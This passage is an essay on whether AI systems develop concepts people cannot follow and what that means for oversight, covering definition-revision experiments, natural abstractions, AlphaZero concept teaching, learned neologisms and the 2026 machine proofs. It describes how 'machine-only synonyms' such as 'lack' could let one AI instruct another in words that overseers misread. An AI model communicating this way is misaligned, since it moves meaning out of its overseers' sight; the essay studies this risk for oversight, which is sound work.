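In the 50-round chains, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%, so most late repairs addressed problems that didn't exist. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made little difference. When Opus played alone, it repeatedly added and removed some conditions. For example, it added or removed the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not merely know facts, about four times per chain.

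Five people, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. For the counterexamples Opus accepted, 53% of the human judgements were rejections (96 of 180, calculated from the reported disagreements). For instance, Opus accepted children's make-believe without rules as a counterexample to a definition of "game" that requires rules. Four of the five people said that such play isn't a game.

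The humans often disagreed with each other too, and Opus agreed with their majority verdict about as well as they agreed among themselves. Its judgments were therefore better than random, but it was too ready to find fault with a definition. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Only Opus rated accuracy, so the evidence for the levelling-off comes from one model's judgments.

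Still, the pattern suggests what could go wrong if AI systems revised their own concepts unsupervised. When a lenient judge accepts a bad counterexample, the definition gains a clause it doesn't need. After fifty rounds, nobody can tell which clauses are useful by reading the definition. The mathematicians who revised "polyhedron" could trace a good condition to a step of Cauchy's proof, but there is no such proof for a definition of "friend". If the sixty measurements in slack-coupling were added this way, some of them may be unnecessary. The official could ask people to judge a sample of the counterexamples that led to them, which would be far less work than understanding the whole formula.

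### Whether machines need new concepts

AM, HR and the Betti-number system were all built to make concepts. A system that only has to solve problems may make fewer, if Asvin G. is right that people need so many concepts because they calculate poorly. Some human proofs already rely heavily on computation. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes combines a classical method for large numbers with a computer check of the cases below about 10²⁷.

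So far, AI mathematics seems to fit this picture. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) judge that AI's visible output has added a great many results without comparably visible changes to mathematical language or the questions mathematicians ask. They cite a complaint about OpenAI's October collection: "Where are the conjectures?"

If this continues, premise 1 of the drift argument may be wrong about the kind of threat people face. Overseers would meet very long arguments in familiar terms rather than new terms they couldn't understand. They might still be unable to follow the arguments in time, but the remedies are different. A proof assistant can check a long argument, and people or programs can look for repeated patterns and name them. Premise 1 could also be true of how a system works but not of what it writes. Implicit concepts may guide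 a system's search for a proof that it then writes in textbook vocabulary, just as they guided AlphaGo's search for moves that were ordinary legal ones.

The opposite view is that machines need concepts too, because the number of possibilities to search grows so quickly. Asvin G. considers a ten-step proof with a hundred options at each step, which gives 10²⁰ possible paths. A machine that tried a billion paths a second would need about 3,200 years. If a good concept left only ten options at each step, the same machine would finish in ten seconds. Similarly, in the domino puzzle, a computer could try every layout on an ordinary chessboard without using colours, but not on a board with a hundred squares on each side, where the colouring argument is as short as before. Faster computers only postpone the need for concepts, so machines would probably benefit from forming new ones on the hardest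 problems.

It is less clear whether these programs would state the concepts they invent. Asvin G. argues that a named concept can pass between minds and combine with other named concepts, which would give a team of different AI systems a reason to define its terms. Identical copies of one system have less reason to, since they already share whatever is implicit in their weights.

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, doubts that current models can form the deepest kind of concept. He distinguishes several sources of new concepts, such as borrowing from physics, as mathematicians did with entropy, and turning an existing practice into an object of study, as Alan Turing did when he based his theoretical machine on a clerk following rules. Gangloff conjectures that current models mainly recombine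 existing ideas, and he thinks skill at this doesn't carry over to inventing a new kind of object. But recombination is hard to separate from invention. AM arrived at numbers by recombining lists, and any formal definition, including that of a group, is built from earlier terms.

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and is taking leave from his university to work at Google DeepMind. In his medal lecture, he suggested that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics and will propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs (Freiberger and Thomas, *ICM 2026*, 2026). If he is right, the shortage of new terms that Hadari and Koberda describe is temporary, and premise 1 will look much stronger.

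### Measuring whether a definition is useful

It would be hard to tell whether Tsimerman's prediction was coming true. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, grades only proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) says that finding the right definitions and conjectures is at least as important as proving things, but the project's organisers say they "do not have concrete proposals" for testing whether AI can do it. Aggarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by using a concept already known to be valuable, which won't work for a new concept.

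Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, suggest one way to measure value. They picture mathematics as a network of statements linked by deductions, in which nearly all the statements are worthless. For example, joining every pair of ten statements with "and", then repeating this with the results, gives roughly 10³² statements after five rounds. In this picture, a good definition compresses the network by making many proofs shorter. Their ten criteria for a machine discoverer require it to propose definitions, select a few as its discoveries and explain its choice. It must also keep making discoveries when it runs on its own output, which AM could not do.

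Asvin G. objects to compression as a measure because it misses the new questions that a concept opens up. Euler's idea of a graph settled a puzzle about bridges, but it was valuable mainly because it let people pose problems they couldn't have posed before. Barkeshli and colleagues also make oversight harder by allowing the machine's reasons to be something other than natural language, such as a compression score. A definition could score very well by shortening thousands of machine proofs and still mean nothing to a human reader. Their criteria do include human evaluation, but of whether the discoveries are good, not of whether people can learn to use them.

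Hadari and Koberda propose an experiment, not yet run, that could at least show how much computing power matters. They would set up many isolated communities of AI agents, vary their computing capacity, starting knowledge and rules of reasoning, and compare the concepts that emerge. If Asvin G. is right about human mathematics, the communities with the least computing power should define the most terms for a given body of results.

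## Concepts found inside trained networks, and attempts to teach them to people

AM and HR printed their definitions, so people could read them. Neural networks output definitions for few of the concepts they use, so researchers have to look for the rest in the networks' internal numbers. Their findings bear on premise 2 of the drift argument, that nothing in how people build AI systems keeps the systems' concepts within human reach without unacceptable drawbacks. One reply is that people needn't build in any such restraint, because learning about the same world leads every good learner towards the same concepts.

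### Whether the world favours certain concepts

The AI researcher John Wentworth calls his version of this reply the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. He proposes that some summaries of the world are so useful that very different learners will arrive at them.

In a sealed box of gas left undisturbed for an hour, temperature and pressure are the same at both ends, so measuring them at one end gives them for the other. Hardly any of the detail about individual molecules' positions and speeds at one end helps predict the other, because collisions scramble it on the way. Tracking temperature and pressure and ignoring the rest is therefore useful for anything that learns to predict gases from a distance, whether a physicist or a neural network.

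Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem, with temperature as one of their examples. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two parts of the gas. A summary is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- once you know the summary, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂;
- you can work out the summary from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but summarise the gas differently, and both summaries meet the first condition. If Alice's summary also meets the second, Bob can work hers out from his. Roughly, this is because Bob's summary has to capture everything that links the two parts, and Alice's can be worked out from either part. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of summary has this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state X₁ or the complete state X₂ as his summary, so Alice's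 has to be computable from each one alone.

If Alice is an AI system and Bob is a person, the theorem gives conditions that guarantee Bob has the information to reconstruct Alice's concept. However, natural summaries don't always exist, and the theorem puts no limit on how long the reconstruction might be. It also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. That assumption fails when a system has learned something people don't know and so predicts better than they do, which is when an overseer most needs a translation.

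The second condition does suggest a test for slack-coupling. The official could ask for one value for each hospital from the first half of a winter's records and another from the second half. If a hospital's two values differ widely, they probably reflect something particular to those weeks rather than a lasting feature of the hospital.

Wentworth and Lorell think that in practice learners largely converge on the same concepts by default. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they already divided up the world much as adults do. They also cite the success of merging separately trained networks. These observations are good evidence that learners share many concepts, but they provide little information about the concepts that only machines have.

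### Comparing networks with one another

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which says that as networks improve, they converge on one shared representation of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers that work like coordinates, so inputs it treats as similar lie close together.

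*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main evidence. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision network found the ten nearest pictures, and a language network found the ten captions nearest to its caption. The score was the share of the two lists that matched, and more capable language models scored higher.

Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with larger collections. With 1,024 pairs, their main two networks scored 0.135, meaning that about 1.4 neighbours in ten matched, compared with about 0.1 in ten by chance. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, or about one match in every twelve lists of ten neighbours. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so it is the same in both networks. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose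 in the vision network, but a caption about the same model of car in the language network. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that scores improved with stronger language models but levelled off among recent ones.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs, including the distances between them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many of these measures favour large networks. Longer lists of numbers produce some similarity even between unrelated inputs. Deeper networks also have more chances to match, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by pairing pictures with random captions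 and counting only similarity above what this produced. The convergence in whole arrangements largely disappeared, but the similarity in which inputs were neighbours remained.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that applying the correction to the best match among layers can remove a trend that may be real. In one family of language models, it turned a clear upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the direction of the trend stayed the same after the correction, so they consider it an open question whether whole arrangements converge. They also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the ten nearest neighbours being much closer in a larger collection.

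Researchers don't agree on what the networks would be converging to, either. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on this point. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in scale and in what they compare, which makes their results hard to compare.

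Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not help overseers much. Most of these tests compare networks with other networks, all trained on people's photographs and captions, so the agreement might come from the world itself or from how people describe it. Agreement on broad categories may also be too coarse to be useful. For example, two systems could identify the same hospitals as busy but make different predictions about which will run out of beds first.

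### What AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero is a better test of whether a network can learn human concepts from the world alone, because it learned chess from the rules and self-play, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network.

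They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and calculated the value of many known concepts in each, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is. Many of these concepts came from the chess program Stockfish, where people had written them by hand. They then fitted a *probe* for each concept. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of the network's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe predicts the concept's value in new positions, the network contains that information in an easily readable form.

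AlphaZero encoded many human concepts at least in part. Most became readable in the network after about 32,000 of its million training steps. It also learned piece values close to those in chess books, with a queen worth far more than a pawn. This is strong evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because AlphaZero could not have got these ideas from human examples.

But the match was incomplete. As AlphaZero improved, its treatment of threats first grew closer to Stockfish's and then moved away from it. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material, the total worth of each side's pieces, became harder to read from the later layers. When the researchers searched the network for recurring patterns without specifying a concept, they could not explain most of those in the later layers. They conclude that their list of concepts mainly covers the earlier layers. AlphaZero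 may therefore start from concepts people know and finish with others.

Even when a probe can detect a concept in a network, the network may not use it. Probes could detect a Stockfish concept called "imbalance" in AlphaZero's early layers, but it had almost no weight in AlphaZero's judgement of who was winning.

McGrath and colleagues also compared how opening moves changed over human history and over AlphaZero's training. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always advanced the king's pawn first, and they tried more alternatives over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all legal moves as about equally good, then narrowed its choice. The researchers trained it four times from different random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. In two runs it gave a pawn move a probability of more than 85%, and in the other two it strongly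 preferred a knight move. Human experts consider the two replies equally good. So the same program can develop different preferences in different training runs when neither option is clearly better.

### Finding chess concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the final version of the chess study used as an example since the first section. They could not use probes for known concepts, so they started from AlphaZero's choices.

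They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each internal number in a layer of the network. If z is the list of internal numbers for a position, the position's score on the concept is v · z, the weighted sum. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred, marked +, with a clearly worse one, marked −. Whatever led AlphaZero to its choice should be at least as strong in the preferred continuation, so they required

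v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at each step t. For a plan that works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. They favoured solutions in which most weights were zero, in order to leave out irrelevant information. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they used only positions in which two versions of it, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

This produced many candidate concepts, including some that people already knew or that applied to only one position. The researchers used two filters to select from them.

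The first was *teachability*. For each candidate they collected positions that illustrated the concept and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

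The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. A concept passed if, for any number of directions used, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. If these percentages apply in sequence, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

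The novelty filter measures what appears in human games, which isn't quite the same as what people know. A grandmaster may have considered an idea and always decided against playing it. The players did describe some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural", which suggests that the ideas behind those moves were unfamiliar to them.

### What the four grandmasters learned

The four players were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed between players. For each concept, they tried four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried four new ones. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles belonged together.

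In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is normally a bad exchange. White is better after it here, but would be losing if Black hadn't advanced the pawn. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this concept and two in the last four.

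These are the overall results. The study keeps the scores anonymous, and a correct answer means the move that AlphaZero chose.

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 52 (46%). The journal article gives the fourth player's second score as 7 out of 15, but the change it reports and the percentages in the 2023 preprint both fit 7 out of 16.

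All four players improved, but there were too few puzzles to show by how much. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and any scores that fit those counts give a standard error of at least 0.3. Some improvement is still likely, but its size is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

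It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player saw only a few. The players may also have learned just to look for strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise, though they think experienced players are less susceptible to it. A control group that studied AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions could have tested this, but the researchers made that comparison only with their machine students. They report no later test, so it is unknown whether the players retained the concepts.

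However, the scores may understate what the players learned. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one. They may have understood the idea without trusting it enough to play it.

What they learned also remained mostly implicit. Schut and colleagues find the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and admit it may be unclear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A grandmaster who had learned the bishop idea could play it, but could not easily write it down for a colleague. This would seriously limit oversight, because each new overseer would have to learn the concept from examples, and a court or a minister could not read the reasons for a decision based on it.

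For premise 2, the study is encouraging about some concepts. But it covers only concepts that a machine student could learn quickly, so it can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, or whether any of the others are alien. After studying AlphaZero's calculations, four of the world's best players still missed its move more than half the time.

### New words for machine concepts

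The grandmasters could manage without names for AlphaZero's concepts, but other people may need them. In a 2025 paper, Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and machines develop *neologisms*, new words that let both refer to the same concept. These would give machines names for human concepts and people names for machine concepts.

One of their reasons is that a word is easier to reuse than a long description. English speakers who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". Another is that a new word reminds people that the machine's concept may differ from the human one, which is easy to forget with a familiar label such as "sentiment".

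Hewitt and colleagues recognise that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. Slack-coupling is already a new word, and having it has not helped the official much. A useful new word also has to name something the learner can understand, at a level of detail that makes the word worth using again.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to create such words. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added a new word to Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. Each training request ended by using the new word to ask for a kind of answer, and training continued so that the model favored a reply showing the concept over its usual reply. They trained separate words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery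 and deliberately wrong answers.

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of the gap to the examples' average of 1.2.

The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, although they had never trained it on a definition. Gemma said the word for wrong answers described incomplete or meaningless replies that were "like a digital shrug". Another model combined Gemma's answers to a series of questions into one longer description. To check an explanation, the researchers substituted it for the new word in the request and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first synonym Gemma offered closed only 25%.

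The check is necessary because some of Gemma's explanations were poor. One new word made the model use "like" very often. Asked for synonyms, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. The researchers had started training the new word from the embedding for "single", so Gemma was probably describing that starting point rather than the meaning the word had acquired.

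Other explanations passed the check but made no sense to people. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, adds that "lack" captured the terse tone of the trained word better than an explicit request for a single sentence did.

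This matters for oversight because an explanation can work for a machine and still mislead a person. If one system instructed another to "give a lack answer", the second might respond exactly as intended, while a person reading the instruction would probably misunderstand it. A familiar word like "lack" is more dangerous here than an invented one like "slack-coupling", because it doesn't look like a technical term and so gives the reader no reason to ask what it means.

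The official could run the researchers' check with a person in place of the model. She could give the system's explanation of slack-coupling to a colleague who hasn't seen the formula, and ask him to rank ten hospitals by their slack-coupling. If his ranking is no better than chance, the explanation has failed, however clear it sounded. A good ranking would show that he can use the concept, but it wouldn't show that he knows where the concept stops working.

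The seven concepts in the main experiment were ones that people already had, so the researchers could recognise a good explanation. In a further experiment, they came closer to a machine's own concept by training a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable. Requests using the word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for requests that gave a few examples instead. But a person can use this word without knowing what makes an answer probable to Gemini. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has worked out when models can describe what they have learned, and suggests that they may do worse with concepts that are less closely tied to particular words.

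### Whether the chess result carries over

The preprint on AlphaZero mentions the hope that doctors could learn from a system that diagnosed cancer better than they do. Schut and colleagues think their method could be a framework for other systems, but they tried it only in chess, where a program can judge a move almost at once. The researchers could therefore mark the puzzles reliably, and the players had a correct continuation to study for each one.

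Many areas that need oversight have nothing like this. Most of the grandmasters studied twelve puzzles, but a bed plan gets only one result a year, so feedback on twelve plans would take twelve winters. Even then, a mild flu season could make a bad plan look good. The official could practise on simulated winters instead, but the simulation would have to include whatever makes slack-coupling matter, and its builders might not know what that is. Records of past winters would help, provided the system had not already used them to choose its sixty measurements.

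The grandmasters were also unusual learners, ranked in the top 0.004% of players. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn concepts beyond it. They add that other learners might need to be taught differently. Few overseers are among the best in the world at the work they oversee, and the study has no results for good club players, who would be more like most overseers.

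## What the AI proofs of 2026 show

Research mathematicians are expert readers, so they are more like the four grandmasters than the official with her bed plan. They can often establish that a result is correct before they understand it. In 2026 AI systems produced several results that no person had been able to reach. People explained one within a day. Another ran to 17 million lines, and at first even its author could not explain all of it. Comparing the two helps show whether machine mathematics is hard to follow because its concepts are strange or because there is so much of it.

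### A counterexample that people explained in a day

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. A map's *Jacobian determinant*, calculated from its partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two points, however far apart, are sent to the same place.

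On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. If u stands for 1 + xy, the three coordinates of the image are

u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

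2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point u is −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the whole calculation in the proof assistant Isabelle and extended the counterexample to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

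The map looked improbable because its coefficients have to satisfy so many conditions. Its polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all of them except the constant must be zero. That makes 1,329 conditions (a post by Tao gives 1,299, apparently a slip). The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to choose, 120 each, so there are more than three conditions for each coefficient. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

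Other people soon gave a geometric explanation, and the day after the announcement Tao wrote out a version that needs little algebraic geometry:

1. Take a linear form L = as + bt and a quadratic form Q = cs² + dst + et², and multiply them. The result is a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three could have been L, so three different pairs give the same cubic. This provides points that share an image.
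2. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, which would give infinitely many pairs instead of three. To prevent this, require the *resultant* of L and Q, a²e − abd + cb², to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q have a root in common, so L's root is now always different from Q's. If someone changes the pair slightly, the product still shows which root came from L. Nearby pairs therefore have different products.
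3. The pairs now form a four-dimensional space, as do the cubics. Cut both down to three dimensions by requiring the coefficient of s²t in the product, ad + bc, to be 1.
4. Show that the remaining pairs form ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. If a isn't zero, the two conditions determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, they reduce to cb² = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c are both 1 while d and e are free. Tao then finds three coordinates that cover both cases.

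With this explanation, the three colliding points make sense. Translated back through Tao's formulas, their shared image is the cubic

s²t − ¼t³ = t(s − ½t)(s + ½t)

and each point corresponds to choosing a different factor as L. The first point takes t, the second takes s − ½t and the third takes s + ½t, up to a sign. What looked like a coincidence among 1,329 equations comes from the fact that a product of three factors can be split in three ways.

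Step 3 could use essentially three kinds of slice, and only one of them makes step 4 work. Tao could verify this by calculation, but he had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

Everything in the explanation is standard algebra, so this result needed no concept that people lacked. But the explanation doesn't show how Fable found the map. Fable may have followed the same reasoning or relied on an implicit concept that nobody has identified. Tao also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

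### An algorithm that people simplified within days

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which many results in computer science had assumed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of letters satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". With 100 letters there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰. Known algorithms could avoid trying all of them, but under the hypothesis the number of steps in every algorithm grows at least as fast as 2 to the power cn, where n is the number of letters and c is some fixed positive number. In the new algorithm, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows.

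Researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simplifying a proof requires working out which parts are unnecessary. AI tools may have helped, but the speed suggests that specialists were soon able to work with the main idea.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood family, have real part ½. This implies the tightest possible bound on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number.

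On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He published the proof itself only as an archive of Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an archive of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. They average only about 21 lines per theorem or lemma, so most must be short, but it is difficult to know which of the 819,000 matter.

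Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him towards the end, and that he was not an expert in some of the fields the proof drew on, particularly the theory of automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions) on larger groups. He paraphrased Claude's summary of those parts and warned that his paraphrase might make no sense. As Maier put it three days after the announcement, nobody, including its author, could explain the proof end to end.

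### What machine checking establishes

Despite this, mathematicians knew within a day that the theorem was true. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks:

- **The statement is right.** Experts had already vetted the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- **The archive compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same exported proof.
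- **It proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's, and not a statement that uses the same words with altered definitions.
- **Every step is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Machines do the last three checks, but the first depends on people who know what a zeta function is. More than a year before the proof existed, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that produced a formal statement of the hypothesis. A human reader has to understand only that statement. Even if the 17 million lines contained hundreds of definitions that nobody had seen, the conclusion would still mean what number theorists take it to mean, because none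 of those definitions appears in it.

This protection disappears when a new concept is part of the conclusion. Suppose the bed-planning system proved in Lean that, in a certain model of hospitals, keeping slack-coupling below 0.4 limits emergency transfers. The official could trust the deduction completely. But she would have to read the definition of slack-coupling to know what the result meant, and a proof assistant couldn't check whether the model resembles her hospitals.

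A readable proof can also be wrong. Williams reports that hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary mathematical prose without AI. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated the proof's 940 pages into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and they found that one step, on which the whole proof depends, is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

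### How long the proof takes to read

Reported page counts for the proof are unreliable. Alpöge wrote in his note that a prose version had passed 250,000 pages, a figure that many people repeated. Maier reports that the length surprised Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, more than the claim to have proved the hypothesis. A few days later Alpöge called the figure a joke. He had expected mathematicians to see the humour, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！* (2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at 60,000 pages but gives no source. It also quotes Alpöge as saying he had gone "off the Lean to lengthmaxx", which suggests he made the document long on purpose. The line count is a better guide, since anyone who downloads the archive can check it.

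Other people began shortening and explaining the proof almost at once. By 30 November McBurnett could list several projects:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, with a reading guide.
- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.
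- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, with Claude drafting, produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust.
- Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the proof, linked line by line to the Lean code.

The table shows roughly how much reading time these projects save, assuming a reader spends ten seconds on each line of Lean or an hour on each page of difficult mathematics, and reads for 40 hours a week.

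| Version | Length | Hours | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original archive | 17 million lines | about 47,000 | about 23 years |
| Shortened archive | 300,000 lines | about 830 | about 21 weeks |
| Rubinstein's exposition | 265 pages | 265 | under 7 weeks |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | 73 | under 2 weeks |
| Rubinstein's outline | 45 pages | 45 | just over a week |

Ten seconds a line is enough to read the code but probably not to understand it. The rows also differ in what they show the reader, who sees every step in the shortened archive but has to accept some steps in the 73 pages because Lean has checked them. Even so, within ten days the time needed to get some grasp of the argument seems to have fallen from decades to weeks. Specialists have spent years on Mochizuki's theory without achieving as much. One difference is that everyone who worked on Alpöge's proof already knew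 it was correct, so a reader who got stuck could be sure the fault was not in the proof.

But AI systems wrote most of these explanations, and Claude was explaining a proof it had helped to find. Lean can check the formal proof, but it can't check whether a prose explanation describes the proof faithfully or picks out the ideas that matter. Links from the prose to the code let readers check individual passages.

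Experts were still at an early stage of understanding the proof. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

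### Whether the proof needed new concepts

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to be closer to a new connection between previously unconnected areas of mathematics than to a new type of mathematics. Many people had expected that only a new type of mathematics could settle the hypothesis. Williams quotes a March 2026 interview in which Tao said he was "pretty sure" that the solution would take one or the other.

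Alpöge's note gives only fragments of the argument, but one of them shows the kind of idea involved. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, one about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov proved an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a function with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000, for instance, has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a tenfold zero at every point being counted, there can be at most 100 such points.

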